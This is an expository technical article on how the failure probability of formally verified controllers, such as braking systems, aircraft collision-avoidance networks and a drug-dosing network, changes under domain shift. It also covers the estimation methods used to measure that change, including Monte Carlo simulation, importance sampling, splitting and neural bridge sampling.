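# How the failure probability of formally verified controllers changes under domain shift in simulation

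## Verified controllers and what their certificates assume

A controller is the program or neural network that chooses a machine's actions from its sensor readings. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the controller takes in the distance to the obstacle ahead and sets the brakes, which slow the car and change the next readings. The controller and the physical system it steers are together called the closed loop, because each affects the other. A formally verified controller comes with a mathematical proof that the closed loop meets a stated safety requirement. The proof is about a model of the closed loop, which is a set of equations for how the machine moves and what its surroundings may do.

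After the proof is finished, roads can get wet, sensors can age, and other drivers can behave unexpectedly. Engineers study such changes in a simulator, a program that computes the machine's motion step by step under conditions they choose. The environment parameters are the quantities they set before or during a run, such as friction, wind, sensor faults or the behaviour of other cars. These vary from run to run, so engineers describe them with a probability distribution. The nominal distribution is the one they assume during design, testing or verification. Domain shift is a change from the nominal distribution to another distribution, or to an environment the model cannot represent, such as a gust when the model has no term for wind.

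Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in a survey of testing methods for safety-critical systems, define a failure as any violation of the specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. The failure probability is the chance that a run violates the safety requirement when the environment is drawn from a given distribution. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three tasks for simulation testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. The last two need a distribution over disturbances, which engineers build from expert knowledge or learn from recorded data.

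Proofs have mostly been used to determine whether failure is possible, and simulation to estimate how often it happens. *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats both within one framework. Studying how a verified controller's failure probability changes under domain shift requires both, because the proof establishes the conditions under which failure is impossible, and the distribution of operating conditions determines how often the environment falls outside them.

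### A certificate is a conditional statement

A certificate is a proof or statistical guarantee that the closed loop meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. When it is a proof, it has this form:

> For every starting state and every value of the environment parameters in the set K, every run of the model meets the requirement.

K is the certified set. A run outside K has not been proved safe, so it may or may not fail.

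A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) starts braking 41 m from a stationary obstacle and slows at a constant rate of *a* metres per second squared. That rate depends on the tyres and the road, so *a* is an environment parameter. The car needs v²/(2a) = 400/(2a) metres to stop. At *a* = 5 it stops in 40 m, with a metre to spare, and harder braking only shortens the distance. This proves that the car stops in time for every *a* of at least 5, and those values form the certified set. The car hits the obstacle only when 400/(2a) exceeds 41, which means *a* below about 4.878, so values between 4.878 and 5 are safe but not covered by the proof.

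Nominally, *a* follows a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 0.5, so the edge of the certified set lies four standard deviations below the mean. On a level road, the hardest possible braking is roughly the friction coefficient times 9.81, so a mean of 7 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.71, which is plausible for dry asphalt. Rain would shift the distribution down. The theorem that the car stops in time if *a* is at least 5 would still be true, but its condition would hold less often.

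### Four kinds of certificate

**Finite-horizon reachability** establishes safety for a limited time by enclosing every state the closed loop can reach. The software begins with a box of possible starting states. It computes a set containing every action the controller could choose from anywhere in that box, then a set containing every state the machine could be in by the next control step, and repeats. If none of the state sets touches the unsafe region before the time limit, no run of the model that starts in the box can reach that region in that time. Exact sets are rarely computable, so the software uses sets that are somewhat too large. The excess compounds from step to step, and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools therefore cannot give guarantees over unlimited time.

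A controller's certificate assumes a range of starting states, the equations of motion, a range for each disturbance and a time limit. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a cruise-control problem that illustrates all of these. The following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s and the lead car at between 32 and 32.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s², and the task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The air drag coefficient is fixed. The certificate doesn't cover a lead car that brakes at −3 m/s², or anything that happens after the 5 seconds.

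**Invariants and barrier certificates** can prove safety with no time limit. An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves after entering. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to obtain one from a function h of the state. The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more, and it must lie within the permitted region. At every point on its boundary, where h = 0, h must not be decreasing over time. By Nagumo's theorem, this condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance if h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary. The designer can therefore check each boundary point instead of searching through all possible trajectories. Such a function is called a barrier certificate, or a control barrier function when the designer is still free to choose the controller.

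The braking car has a simple one. Let d be the remaining distance and v the speed, and take h = d − v²/10, the distance left minus the distance the car needs at 5 m/s². Whenever h is at least zero, so is d, and the car has not hit anything. At the start h = 41 − 40 = 1. During braking d shrinks at rate v while v shrinks at rate *a*, so h changes at the rate

−v + v·a/5 = v(a/5 − 1),

which is non-negative for a moving car exactly when *a* is at least 5. At *a* = 4.9 the condition fails and the proof with it, yet the car stops with 18 cm to spare. The unproved strip between 4.878 and 5 comes from the choice of h, and here a sharper h would close it. With more variables the sharpest choice is hard to find. Wang and colleagues recommend a numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for approximating the largest possible safe set, but in its classical form only for systems with few state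 variables and known equations.

They assume a deterministic system with known dynamics and bounded controls. Their guarantee "for all time" therefore holds only while the environment, including its friction, matches the equations. The same limit applies to a shield, which checks the controller's actions as it runs and replaces any not proved safe. Wang and colleagues call this a safety filter, and it depends on the same assumptions as the function h it uses.

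**Probabilistic model checking** suits environments where chance is part of the model and an absolute guarantee is impossible. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The failure probability is 1 in a failed state and 0 in any state that cannot lead to failure. For every other state, it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each. Solving these linear equations gives a failure probability that can be compared with a threshold, such as one failure in a million runs.

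Here the certificate's assumptions include the transition probabilities, so a domain shift can make the certificate inapplicable even if every individual run is still possible under the model. Badings (2025) notes that as systems gain more physical and AI components, nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and many existing algorithms then no longer apply. Badings instead writes the probabilities as functions of parameters and considers two cases. In one, the analyst knows only a set of possible parameter values and seeks a guarantee that holds even for the worst of them. In the other, the parameters follow a probability distribution.

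**Statistical certificates** require only a simulator and a way to sample its environment parameters, not equations of motion. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). Setting that bound to 5% gives p = ln(20)/N. After 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.001.

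The argument requires that the runs be independent and that deployment follow the same distribution as the sampling. In the braking example nearly all the sampled decelerations would fall between 5.5 and 8.5, so thousands of clean runs would be almost no evidence about what happens at 4.8. (Statisticians can widen the bound to allow for a shift of limited size.)

### What the tools can now prove

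A certificate holds only inside its certified set, so its usefulness depends heavily on how large a set the verification software can handle. Two competitions in 2026 give a fair indication of that size. Sasaki and colleagues report on the competition for closed-loop neural-network controllers, which tested four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved ones barely changed.

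The size of a certified set depends on the strength of the verification software as well as the quality of the controller, and a controller may be safe far beyond that set. Many of the proofs are fast. CORA needed about 3 seconds for the cruise-control problem and 33 seconds for a quadrotor with 12 state variables over a 5-second flight. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes for the same quadrotor. JuliaReach could not verify it for the full starting region, in which each position and velocity coordinate ranges over ±0.4, and succeeded only after its developers cut the range to ±0.004. Most tools failed on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, with a control step every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA solved it for a starting box at 40% of its original width in each dimension. A spacecraft-docking problem remains unsolved, although every simulation appeared safe, because the enclosing sets grow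 too large to prove anything.

More important for domain shift, the environment varies little in these problems. The tools cover boxes of starting states, but most physical constants are fixed at single values. The pendulums have a friction coefficient of zero, a cart in another problem moves on a frictionless surface, and the only disturbance to a small wheeled vehicle is an acceleration error of at most 0.0001.

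One problem does let an outside agent vary. In it, an aircraft collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot then picks an acceleration from a permitted set. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, both CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system when they assumed that the pilot always picks the middle value. Both found violations when they assumed that the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. Only the assumed pilot behaviour differed between the two cases. Details of timing can matter as much. Three tools verified a single-pendulum controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, but the immrax team, whose tool treats the feedback as continuous, found that the same network fails.

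Besides neural controllers, this competition includes categories for linear and nonlinear systems, theorem proving and the search for failures, according to the collected abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26*. In the nonlinear category, six tools were applied to seven problems. One of them, the proof assistant KeYmaera X, supports invariants without a time limit.

Verifiers that check only the network, and not the machine it controls, can handle far larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for the classifier, each of which limits how changes to the pixels can affect its answer. Three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision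 avoidance, with a limit of about two minutes per question. In the original work, some of these questions took days and some runs never finished.

These results cover only a network's inputs and outputs. A network that always gives the specified output can still steer a car into a wall if the specification ignores how the car moves. Some of the competition's problems address this by including the physics in the network. In one set, which tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, three tools settled all 12 instances: six certificates were valid and six were not. Another set concerns the stability of a flying quadrotor, and two tools settled all 80 instances. To make these instances tractable, the proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs hold for this approximation, and any error in it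 is another way the real quadrotor can differ from the certified model.

Trusting a certificate also means assuming that the verifier is correct. Ladner and colleagues counted each verifier's answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one. Second-placed Vibecheck, which its makers call "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI), and third-placed PyRAT had none in the main track. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94, nnenum had 58, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Many verification algorithms also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but deployed networks round, so whether an input very close to a property's boundary satisfies the property can depend on the software that runs the network.

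### The assumptions of one certified system

Vancomycert (Sirman et al., June 2026) is a good example of all this because its theorem has no time limit and its conditions are explicit. The controller is a small neural network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The theorem states that the concentration never exceeds a safety limit, C_safe.

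In the model, one oral dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The curve climbs to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and declines afterwards. The proof needs one fact about the network: at any current concentration c up to the limit, the dose it chooses must peak at no more than C_safe − c. This condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou, a solver for properties of neural networks, can check it.

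A proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a mathematical argument, covers the rest by induction on the number of doses. By the time a new dose arrives, the concentration from every earlier dose has peaked and can only decline. The total therefore never exceeds the current concentration plus the new dose's peak, and the checked condition keeps that sum below the limit. Splitting the work this way avoids the time limit of reachability tools, since no enclosing set has to be propagated over thousands of steps.

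A hospital could check several of the conditions at admission. The patient must be 18 to 89 years old and weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, a white cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and a starting concentration no higher than the limit. The time between doses must be at least as long as the time to peak, and kₐ must differ from kₑ because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

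The Rocq argument holds for any admissible values of kₐ, kₑ and V, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time, which the engineers must supply. A patient's elimination rate, kₑ, depends on kidney function, which can worsen during treatment. Substituting the time of the peak into the formula gives a peak concentration of (D/V)·(kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ)). With illustrative rates of kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, that is 0.774·D/V. If kₑ halves to 0.05, the same dose peaks at 0.854·D/V, about 10% higher. The proof would still be correct, but a network that doses up to its proved limit would then overshoot the safe concentration by about 10% in a patient with no drug yet in the blood.

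The form of the model adds other assumptions. It treats the body as a single compartment, although multi-compartment models are more accurate for this drug, and it gives the network the exact concentration, with no measurement error. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin by infusion for most severe infections because the gut absorbs so little of it. Modelling an infusion would need a different concentration curve and a new proof. In the published definitions, the total concentration includes only the doses that the controller has given, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose and is ignored after that. This omission looks easy to repair, since the same induction works with a declining term added for the earlier drug.

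Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without rechecking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the theorem, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The requirement covers only overdoses, so a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

The theorem does not involve a distribution over patients. To know how often the certificate would apply on its wards, a hospital would have to find out how kₐ, kₑ and V vary among the people it admits and how far they drift during treatment.

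## Failure probability when the environment distribution shifts

Engineers who know how often a proof's conditions hold can put an upper bound on the controller's failure probability. They can use the same calculation to identify which changes in the environment can raise that probability.

### Failures inside and outside the certified set

Let θ stand for everything that varies from run to run, meaning the environment parameters and the starting state. Let D be the distribution of θ, and let f(θ) be the chance that a run with that θ fails. (If the simulator has no other source of randomness, f(θ) is either 0 or 1.) The failure probability is the average of f, weighted by how likely D makes each θ:

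p(D) = ∫ f(θ) D(θ) dθ.

Every θ lies either in the certified set K or outside it, so the failure probability has two parts:

p(D) = P(θ in K and the run fails) + P(θ outside K and the run fails).

Suppose that the proof is sound and that the simulator follows the same equations as the model. Then f is zero everywhere in K, the first part vanishes, and

p(D) = P(θ outside K) × P(the run fails, given θ outside K) ≤ P(θ outside K).

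For the braking car, K is the set of decelerations *a* that are at least 5 m/s², and the car crashes when *a* is below about 4.878 m/s². If the mean of *a* falls while its standard deviation stays at 0.5 m/s², the probabilities change as follows.

| Mean of *a* (m/s²) | Chance of leaving K (the bound) | Chance of a crash | Share of runs outside K that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000032 | 0.000011 | 35% |
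| 6.5 | 0.00135 | 0.00059 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0124 | 55% |

Lowering the mean braking from 7 to 6 makes a crash about 1,100 times as likely. Nearly all of the increase comes from the probability of leaving K, which grows about 720-fold, while the share of those runs that end in a crash grows only 1.6-fold. The bound is about three times the actual crash probability at a mean of 7 and less than twice at 6, because it counts values between 4.878 and 5 as failures, although they are safe but not proved so. A formula gives f exactly here, but most real controllers have no such formula, so engineers have to estimate these probabilities by simulation.

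Subtracting the failure probabilities under two distributions D and D′ leaves an integral over the region outside K alone:

p(D′) − p(D) = ∫ f(θ) [D′(θ) − D(θ)] dθ, taken over θ outside K.

A worst-case proof is therefore unaffected by any reweighting inside K, and the failure probability depends only on the distribution outside K. Average friction is a poor guide to risk here. On a road so slippery that *a* is always between 5 and 5.1, the car brakes far worse than on dry asphalt, yet its crash probability is zero. On the dry road, the crash probability is 0.000011 because the normal distribution has a tail below 4.878.

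The bound is more useful the larger K is. Many problems in the 2026 competition for neural-network controllers fix friction at a single value. Under any continuous distribution, friction has zero probability of equaling that value exactly, so the bound on failure probability is 1 no matter how good the controller is.

Parameters that change during a run are more likely to violate the proof's assumptions, because every value they take must satisfy them. If the wind exceeds the verified range with probability 0.001 in each second, independently, a 40-second flight leaves K with probability 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. For a one-hour flight, the probability is 97%, even if the proof has no time limit.

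Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, apply similar reasoning while the system runs. They write the condition for verified safety as a logical formula over the proof's assumptions, estimate the probability that each assumption currently holds, and combine the estimates. In two case studies, the combined estimate was better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. When a proof needs several assumptions, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to add the assumptions' probabilities of failing. This sum is never less than the probability of leaving K, even if the assumptions tend to fail together.

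Engineers can also lower the bound by enlarging K. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to do this for a system that uses a neural network for perception. An algorithm computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, so the proof excludes no output unnecessarily. The method needs no probabilities, and a monitor can check the assumption at run time.

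### Three kinds of shift

Using this decomposition, domain shifts can be sorted into three groups. The first only changes how likely the conditions inside K are relative to each other. The second moves probability outside K. The third changes something for which the model has no parameter, so the argument that f is zero inside K no longer applies.

VerticalCAS is an open-source set of nine small neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, loosely inspired by early versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) sets out to prove that VerticalCAS prevents near mid-air collisions with an intruder in level flight. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

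The analysis first assumed that the pilot responds to each type of alert with one fixed acceleration, such as 12.2 ft/s² upwards for "climb". It then allowed the acceleration to differ from that value by up to δ in either direction. At the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the guaranteed minimum vertical separation was 390 feet for δ = 0 and 101 feet for δ = 5. At δ = 6 it was 12 feet, and the proof failed.

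The proof for δ = 5 holds whether most pilots respond briskly or sluggishly, as long as all of them stay within 5 ft/s² of the assumed values. It does not cover pilots outside that range, though they may still be safe, since the verification failure at δ = 6 could come from the method's over-approximation.

In the basic model, pilots also respond immediately. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a delay of up to three seconds, they found many reachable collisions even at δ = 0. A pilot still following an old instruction to climb could pass the intruder's altitude, which made the network reverse its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. The proof succeeded again once they blocked second reversals. A modeled delay is a parameter with its own certified range, but the proof does not cover delays missing from the model.

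Suppose the braking car's brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, and the model leaves this out. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 extra metres, so it now crashes whenever *a* is below 200/39, or about 5.13. With the mean still at 7, the crash probability is 0.000091, nearly three times the supposed upper bound of 0.000032, because values between 5 and 5.13 are in the certified set but now lead to crashes.

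Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, draw a similar line. They distinguish a real system that follows the model's equations with different noise from one that may be very different from the model, and they offer a way to handle both. They define the robustness of a run as its smallest distance from violating the requirement. If the real system's trajectory never strays more than Δ from the corresponding trajectory in the model, the robustness can fall by at most Δ. The real system can then fail only in runs where the model's robustness is Δ or less, so

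P(the real system fails) ≤ P(robustness in the model ≤ Δ).

For the delayed brakes, Δ is 2 metres, and the modelled car stops with 2 metres or less to spare exactly when *a* is at most 5.13. The inequality again gives 0.000091, which is exact here because the delay always reduces the stopping margin by the full 2 metres.

Δ is hard to find. Cleaveland and colleagues derive it from limits on how fast the system's functions can change, but this bound grows with time and may be very loose. They can also estimate the gap from paired trajectories of the two systems, but they point out that anyone who has trajectories from the real system could use them to measure its risk directly. A later section covers practical cases where verified models differ from their simulators, and how large such gaps can be.

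### Certificates that depend on the distribution

A worst-case proof shows that f is zero at every point of K. A probabilistic or statistical certificate shows only that the average of f is small under a particular distribution, so a shift can invalidate it even without introducing new conditions.

If a drone fails whenever crosswinds reach 14 to 15 m/s, and only then, and those winds occur in 0.05% of nominal runs, its failure probability is 0.0005, which meets a limit of 0.001. At a windier site where they occur in 1% of runs, the failure probability is 0.01, ten times the limit, even though every wind at that site can also occur in nominal runs. Testing may not have revealed the problem, since 3,000 nominal runs have a 22% chance of containing no failure.

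*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a controller trained to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The turbulence was uniformly random in both training and testing. After 1.4 million training steps, the controller flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. A worst-case analysis then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, with 72 regions of concrete counterexamples. The controller was vulnerable to particular sequences of gusts that uniform randomness almost never produces. Even if each test step counted as an independent trial, the test would only limit the crash rate to about one in 10,000 steps, and only for uniform turbulence. A site where gusts tend to persist could produce the dangerous sequences much more often with winds of the same strength.

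*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a distribution of inputs. The method finds regions of inputs that are certainly safe and regions that are certainly unsafe. The failure probability is at least the probability of the unsafe regions and at most one minus the probability of the safe ones. These regions remain correct when the input distribution changes, so an engineer could reuse them and recalculate their probabilities under the new distribution. The range might become much wider, though, because the method refines regions in an order that depends on their probability under the original distribution.

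### A probability bound for aircraft collision avoidance

Worst-case analysis labels a system unsafe if any sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely the sequence. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford (2021) instead estimated the probability of a collision with VerticalCAS. Their two-stage method ties the guarantee to an assumed distribution of pilot behaviour.

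The first stage replaces the network with a simpler, more pessimistic description of its behavior. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each takes as inputs the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Katz and colleagues divided this continuous input space into box-shaped cells and used the verification tool Reluval to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in each cell. They then assumed that the network could give any of those advisories at any point in the cell. This over-approximated policy includes all of the network's actual behavior, along with some advisories that the network would not give at particular points.

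To limit the excess, the software split cells with more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size. It first evaluated the network at each cell's corners, and if the advisories there differed, it split the cell without calling the verifier. This cut the first stage to 11 minutes, from an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

The second stage is probabilistic model checking. Cells in which the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision get probability 1, and the calculation works outwards from there. In each second an advisory can have several outcomes, depending on how the two aircraft accelerate. For outcome i, with probability pᵢ, the software finds all the cells that the aircraft might enter and takes the one with the highest collision probability. The bound for a cell c is then

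P(c) = the maximum, over the advisories possible in c, of Σᵢ pᵢ × (the highest P among the cells reachable under outcome i).

For example, suppose a "climb" advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they lead to have collision probabilities of 0.01, 0 and 0.1. The bound for "climb" is 0.005 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.025. If the network might also output "do not climb" somewhere in the same cell, and the bound for that advisory is 0.04, the cell's bound is 0.04. Taking the worst cell for each outcome and the worst advisory for each cell can only raise the estimate, so it is never below the true collision probability under the assumed model.

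The upper bound on the failure probability can be far above the actual probability. In a trial with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the bound was 1, and therefore useless, until the software also split cells whose possible successors had very different collision probabilities. As the number of cells rose from 340,000 to 12 million, the bound fell to 0.0268, with the same controller and assumed probabilities.

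The analysis of the full problem took about 10 days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, it gave a collision probability of at most 0.0605 from any starting state in the model's range, and at most 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight.

These figures depend on the following assumptions about how the aircraft accelerate, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

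- The intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8, with equal probability.
- After a "climb" advisory, the pilot's own aircraft accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5 or at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2. "Descend" advisories mirror this, and strengthened advisories use g/2.5 in place of the milder response.
- The pilot acts on the previous second's advisory, which builds in a short delay.

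The model draws new accelerations every second, and the draws are independent given the advisories. An error rate of 20% per second is pessimistic in one respect, but independence makes long runs of errors rare. The chance of five wrong responses in a row after "climb" advisories is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If the error rate doubled to 40%, that chance would be 0.0102, which is 32 times as high. Suppose instead that one pilot in five misreads the display and goes the wrong way throughout, while the others never do. The error rate in any given second is still 20%, but the chance of five errors in a row is 0.2, which is 625 times the original figure. The model already allowed all of these sequences, so both changes only alter their probabilities, and the bound of 0.0605 does not apply to either change.

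Simulation lemmas limit how much a change in the transition probabilities can raise the failure probability. If the old and new probabilities differ by at most ε in each one-second step (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event), the two systems can be simulated side by side so that they diverge with probability at most ε per step. Over H steps, the failure probability then rises by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is at most Hε. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a shielding method for reinforcement learning, uses a closely related result to bound the error from model-checking estimated transition probabilities.

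This limit is weak for the collision-avoidance system. Raising the pilot's error rate from 20% to 25% gives ε = 0.05, which allows the failure probability to increase by up to 0.87 over 40 seconds. To guarantee an increase below 0.01, the assumed probabilities would have to be right to within about 0.00025 per second, and anyone is unlikely to measure pilot behaviour that accurately. Rerunning the model checker with new probabilities would give a much tighter answer. Katz and colleagues left other models of pilot response to future work.

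### Work since 2021

Teuber and colleagues later returned to worst-case proofs. They started from a set of manoeuvres already proved safe for unlimited time and checked whether VerticalCAS networks ever advise anything outside it. For an intruder in level flight, and leaving aside "clear of conflict" messages, two of the eight networks passed, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six had thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one case the network reversed an earlier "climb" advisory, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. These results are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proofs, which covered smaller networks and made different assumptions about starting states and pilots. The two successful proofs don't depend on how likely each pilot behaviour is, so they hold under any shift in distribution that stays within their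 assumptions.

Other researchers kept the probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extends the approach from controllers to networks that generate a sequence one element at a time. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the dependence on assumed probabilities more directly by replacing each transition probability with an interval estimated from data. The model checker then uses the worst-case values within the intervals, so the resulting certificate holds for any transition probabilities inside them. For a new environment, they collect more data and calculate how likely it is that its transition probabilities lie within the old intervals.

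The researchers tested this on a simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. The certificate guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.5837, and in the original environment every run succeeded. The researchers then added a constant bias to the noise. The success rate fell to 0.505 with a bias of 2.45 units and to 0.025 with a bias of 3, which is a failure rate of 97.5%. Because the noise was Gaussian, every biased estimate had already been possible, if only with a tiny probability, so this shift too was a reweighting.

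The check on new data detected the shift. Its confidence that the old intervals still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unshifted datasets and zero in all ten shifted ones. But even the smallest bias among those ten halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues left out milder shifts because they could not conclusively classify them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would detect a certificate that is only starting to fail. The reported confidence is also a median over the states, so it can be high even if the intervals are wrong in nearly half of them. If those include the states just before a collision, the check could pass an environment in which the guarantee is false.

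## Estimating failure probability across shifted simulations

In the basic experiment for measuring the effect of a shift, engineers keep the controller fixed and vary the environment distribution. They simulate N independent runs at each setting, such as a mean deceleration of 7, 6.5 or 6 m/s², and count the failures. They then plot the fraction of failed runs against the size of the shift, with a confidence interval at each point.

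In plain Monte Carlo simulation, if k of the N runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/N, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/N). The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval, which is unreliable when k is small. The exact binomial interval runs from the value of p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the value at which k or fewer would. For 12 crashes in 1,000 runs, a typical result at a mean of 6, the exact interval is 0.6% to 2.1%.

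If no run fails, only the upper confidence limit matters. By the same argument as for statistical certificates, the failure probability could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence after 1,000 runs without a failure. For the braking car at a mean of 7, that limit is about 270 times the true value. A later section describes a network that had no crashes in 1,000 runs, although verification disproved its safety.

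Settings with no observed failures can distort the whole plot. With 1,000 runs at each setting, the most likely result is no crashes at a mean of 7 and none at 6.5, although a crash is more than 50 times as likely at 6.5. The curve looks flat until it jumps at 6, even though the risk was already rising. Using the same random numbers at every setting makes the differences between points less noisy, but it can't help where neither point has a failure.

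*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the plain estimate as (1 − p)/(pN). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, so safer controllers require more runs. For the braking car at a mean of 7, it takes about 9 million.

### Making failures more frequent

**Importance sampling** draws the runs from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q:

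p(D) = ∫ f(θ) D(θ) dθ = ∫ f(θ) [D(θ)/q(θ)] q(θ) dθ.

The estimate is the average of f(θ)·D(θ)/q(θ) over runs drawn from q. Each run is weighted by the likelihood ratio D(θ)/q(θ), so a failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under D has a weight of 1/1,000.

For the braking car, engineers could centre the sampling distribution q on the crash threshold of 4.878 m/s² and keep the standard deviation at 0.5. About half the runs would then crash, and 1,000 runs would be enough to estimate the nominal crash probability to within a relative error of 7%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 19 million runs for the same accuracy.

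A certificate can provide a good q without guesswork. If no run inside the certified set K can fail, engineers need to simulate only conditions outside K and multiply the fraction of failures by the probability that conditions fall outside K. At a mean of 7, that probability is 0.000032, and 35% of the runs outside K crash, so 1,000 such runs give a relative error of about 4%. This method depends on the simulator matching the proved model, so it's worth simulating some conditions inside K to check.

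**Splitting** needs a score for how close each run came to failing, but no prior knowledge of where the failures are. It breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. At a mean of 7, the braking car stops with less than 8 m to spare in 3.0% of runs. Of those runs, 2.4% have less than 4 m to spare, and of those, 1.5% crash. The crash probability is the product of these three fractions, 0.000011.

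To estimate each factor, the software keeps the runs that reached the current level, copies them, and changes their conditions slightly at random. It rejects any change that takes a run back above the level. If the copies were independent, 10,000 runs per level would give a relative error of about 12%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 6.6 million runs to match that. In practice, the copies resemble the runs they came from, so the saving is smaller. Splitting can also miss failures altogether if no near misses lead up to them.

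**Neural bridge sampling**, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced, replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. Let m(θ) be the margin by which a run is safe, or zero if it fails. Each stage samples from a density proportional to

D(θ) · exp(−β·m(θ)).

At β = 0 this is the original distribution, and as β grows, failures and near misses take over. The algorithm works as follows:

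1. From the current runs, it calculates how much of the total probability mass a larger β would remove, and it picks the largest β that leaves a preset fraction.
2. It resamples the runs according to their new weights and moves each one using the gradient of m. The gradient points towards greater safety, so the opposite direction leads towards failure. The moves follow a scheme, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, that keeps the samples faithful to the new density.
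3. It estimates the ratio of the two stages' total masses by comparing both with a "bridge" density, their geometric mean.
4. It repeats these steps until a preset share of the runs fail. The failure probability is the product of all the ratios times the final share of failures.

The ratios are accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. To increase the overlap, the method trains an invertible neural network at each stage that maps the samples to a roughly Gaussian distribution. Training requires no further simulation, but using the network adds two simulator calls per sample at each stage. In theory, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log p, compared with 1/p for plain Monte Carlo.

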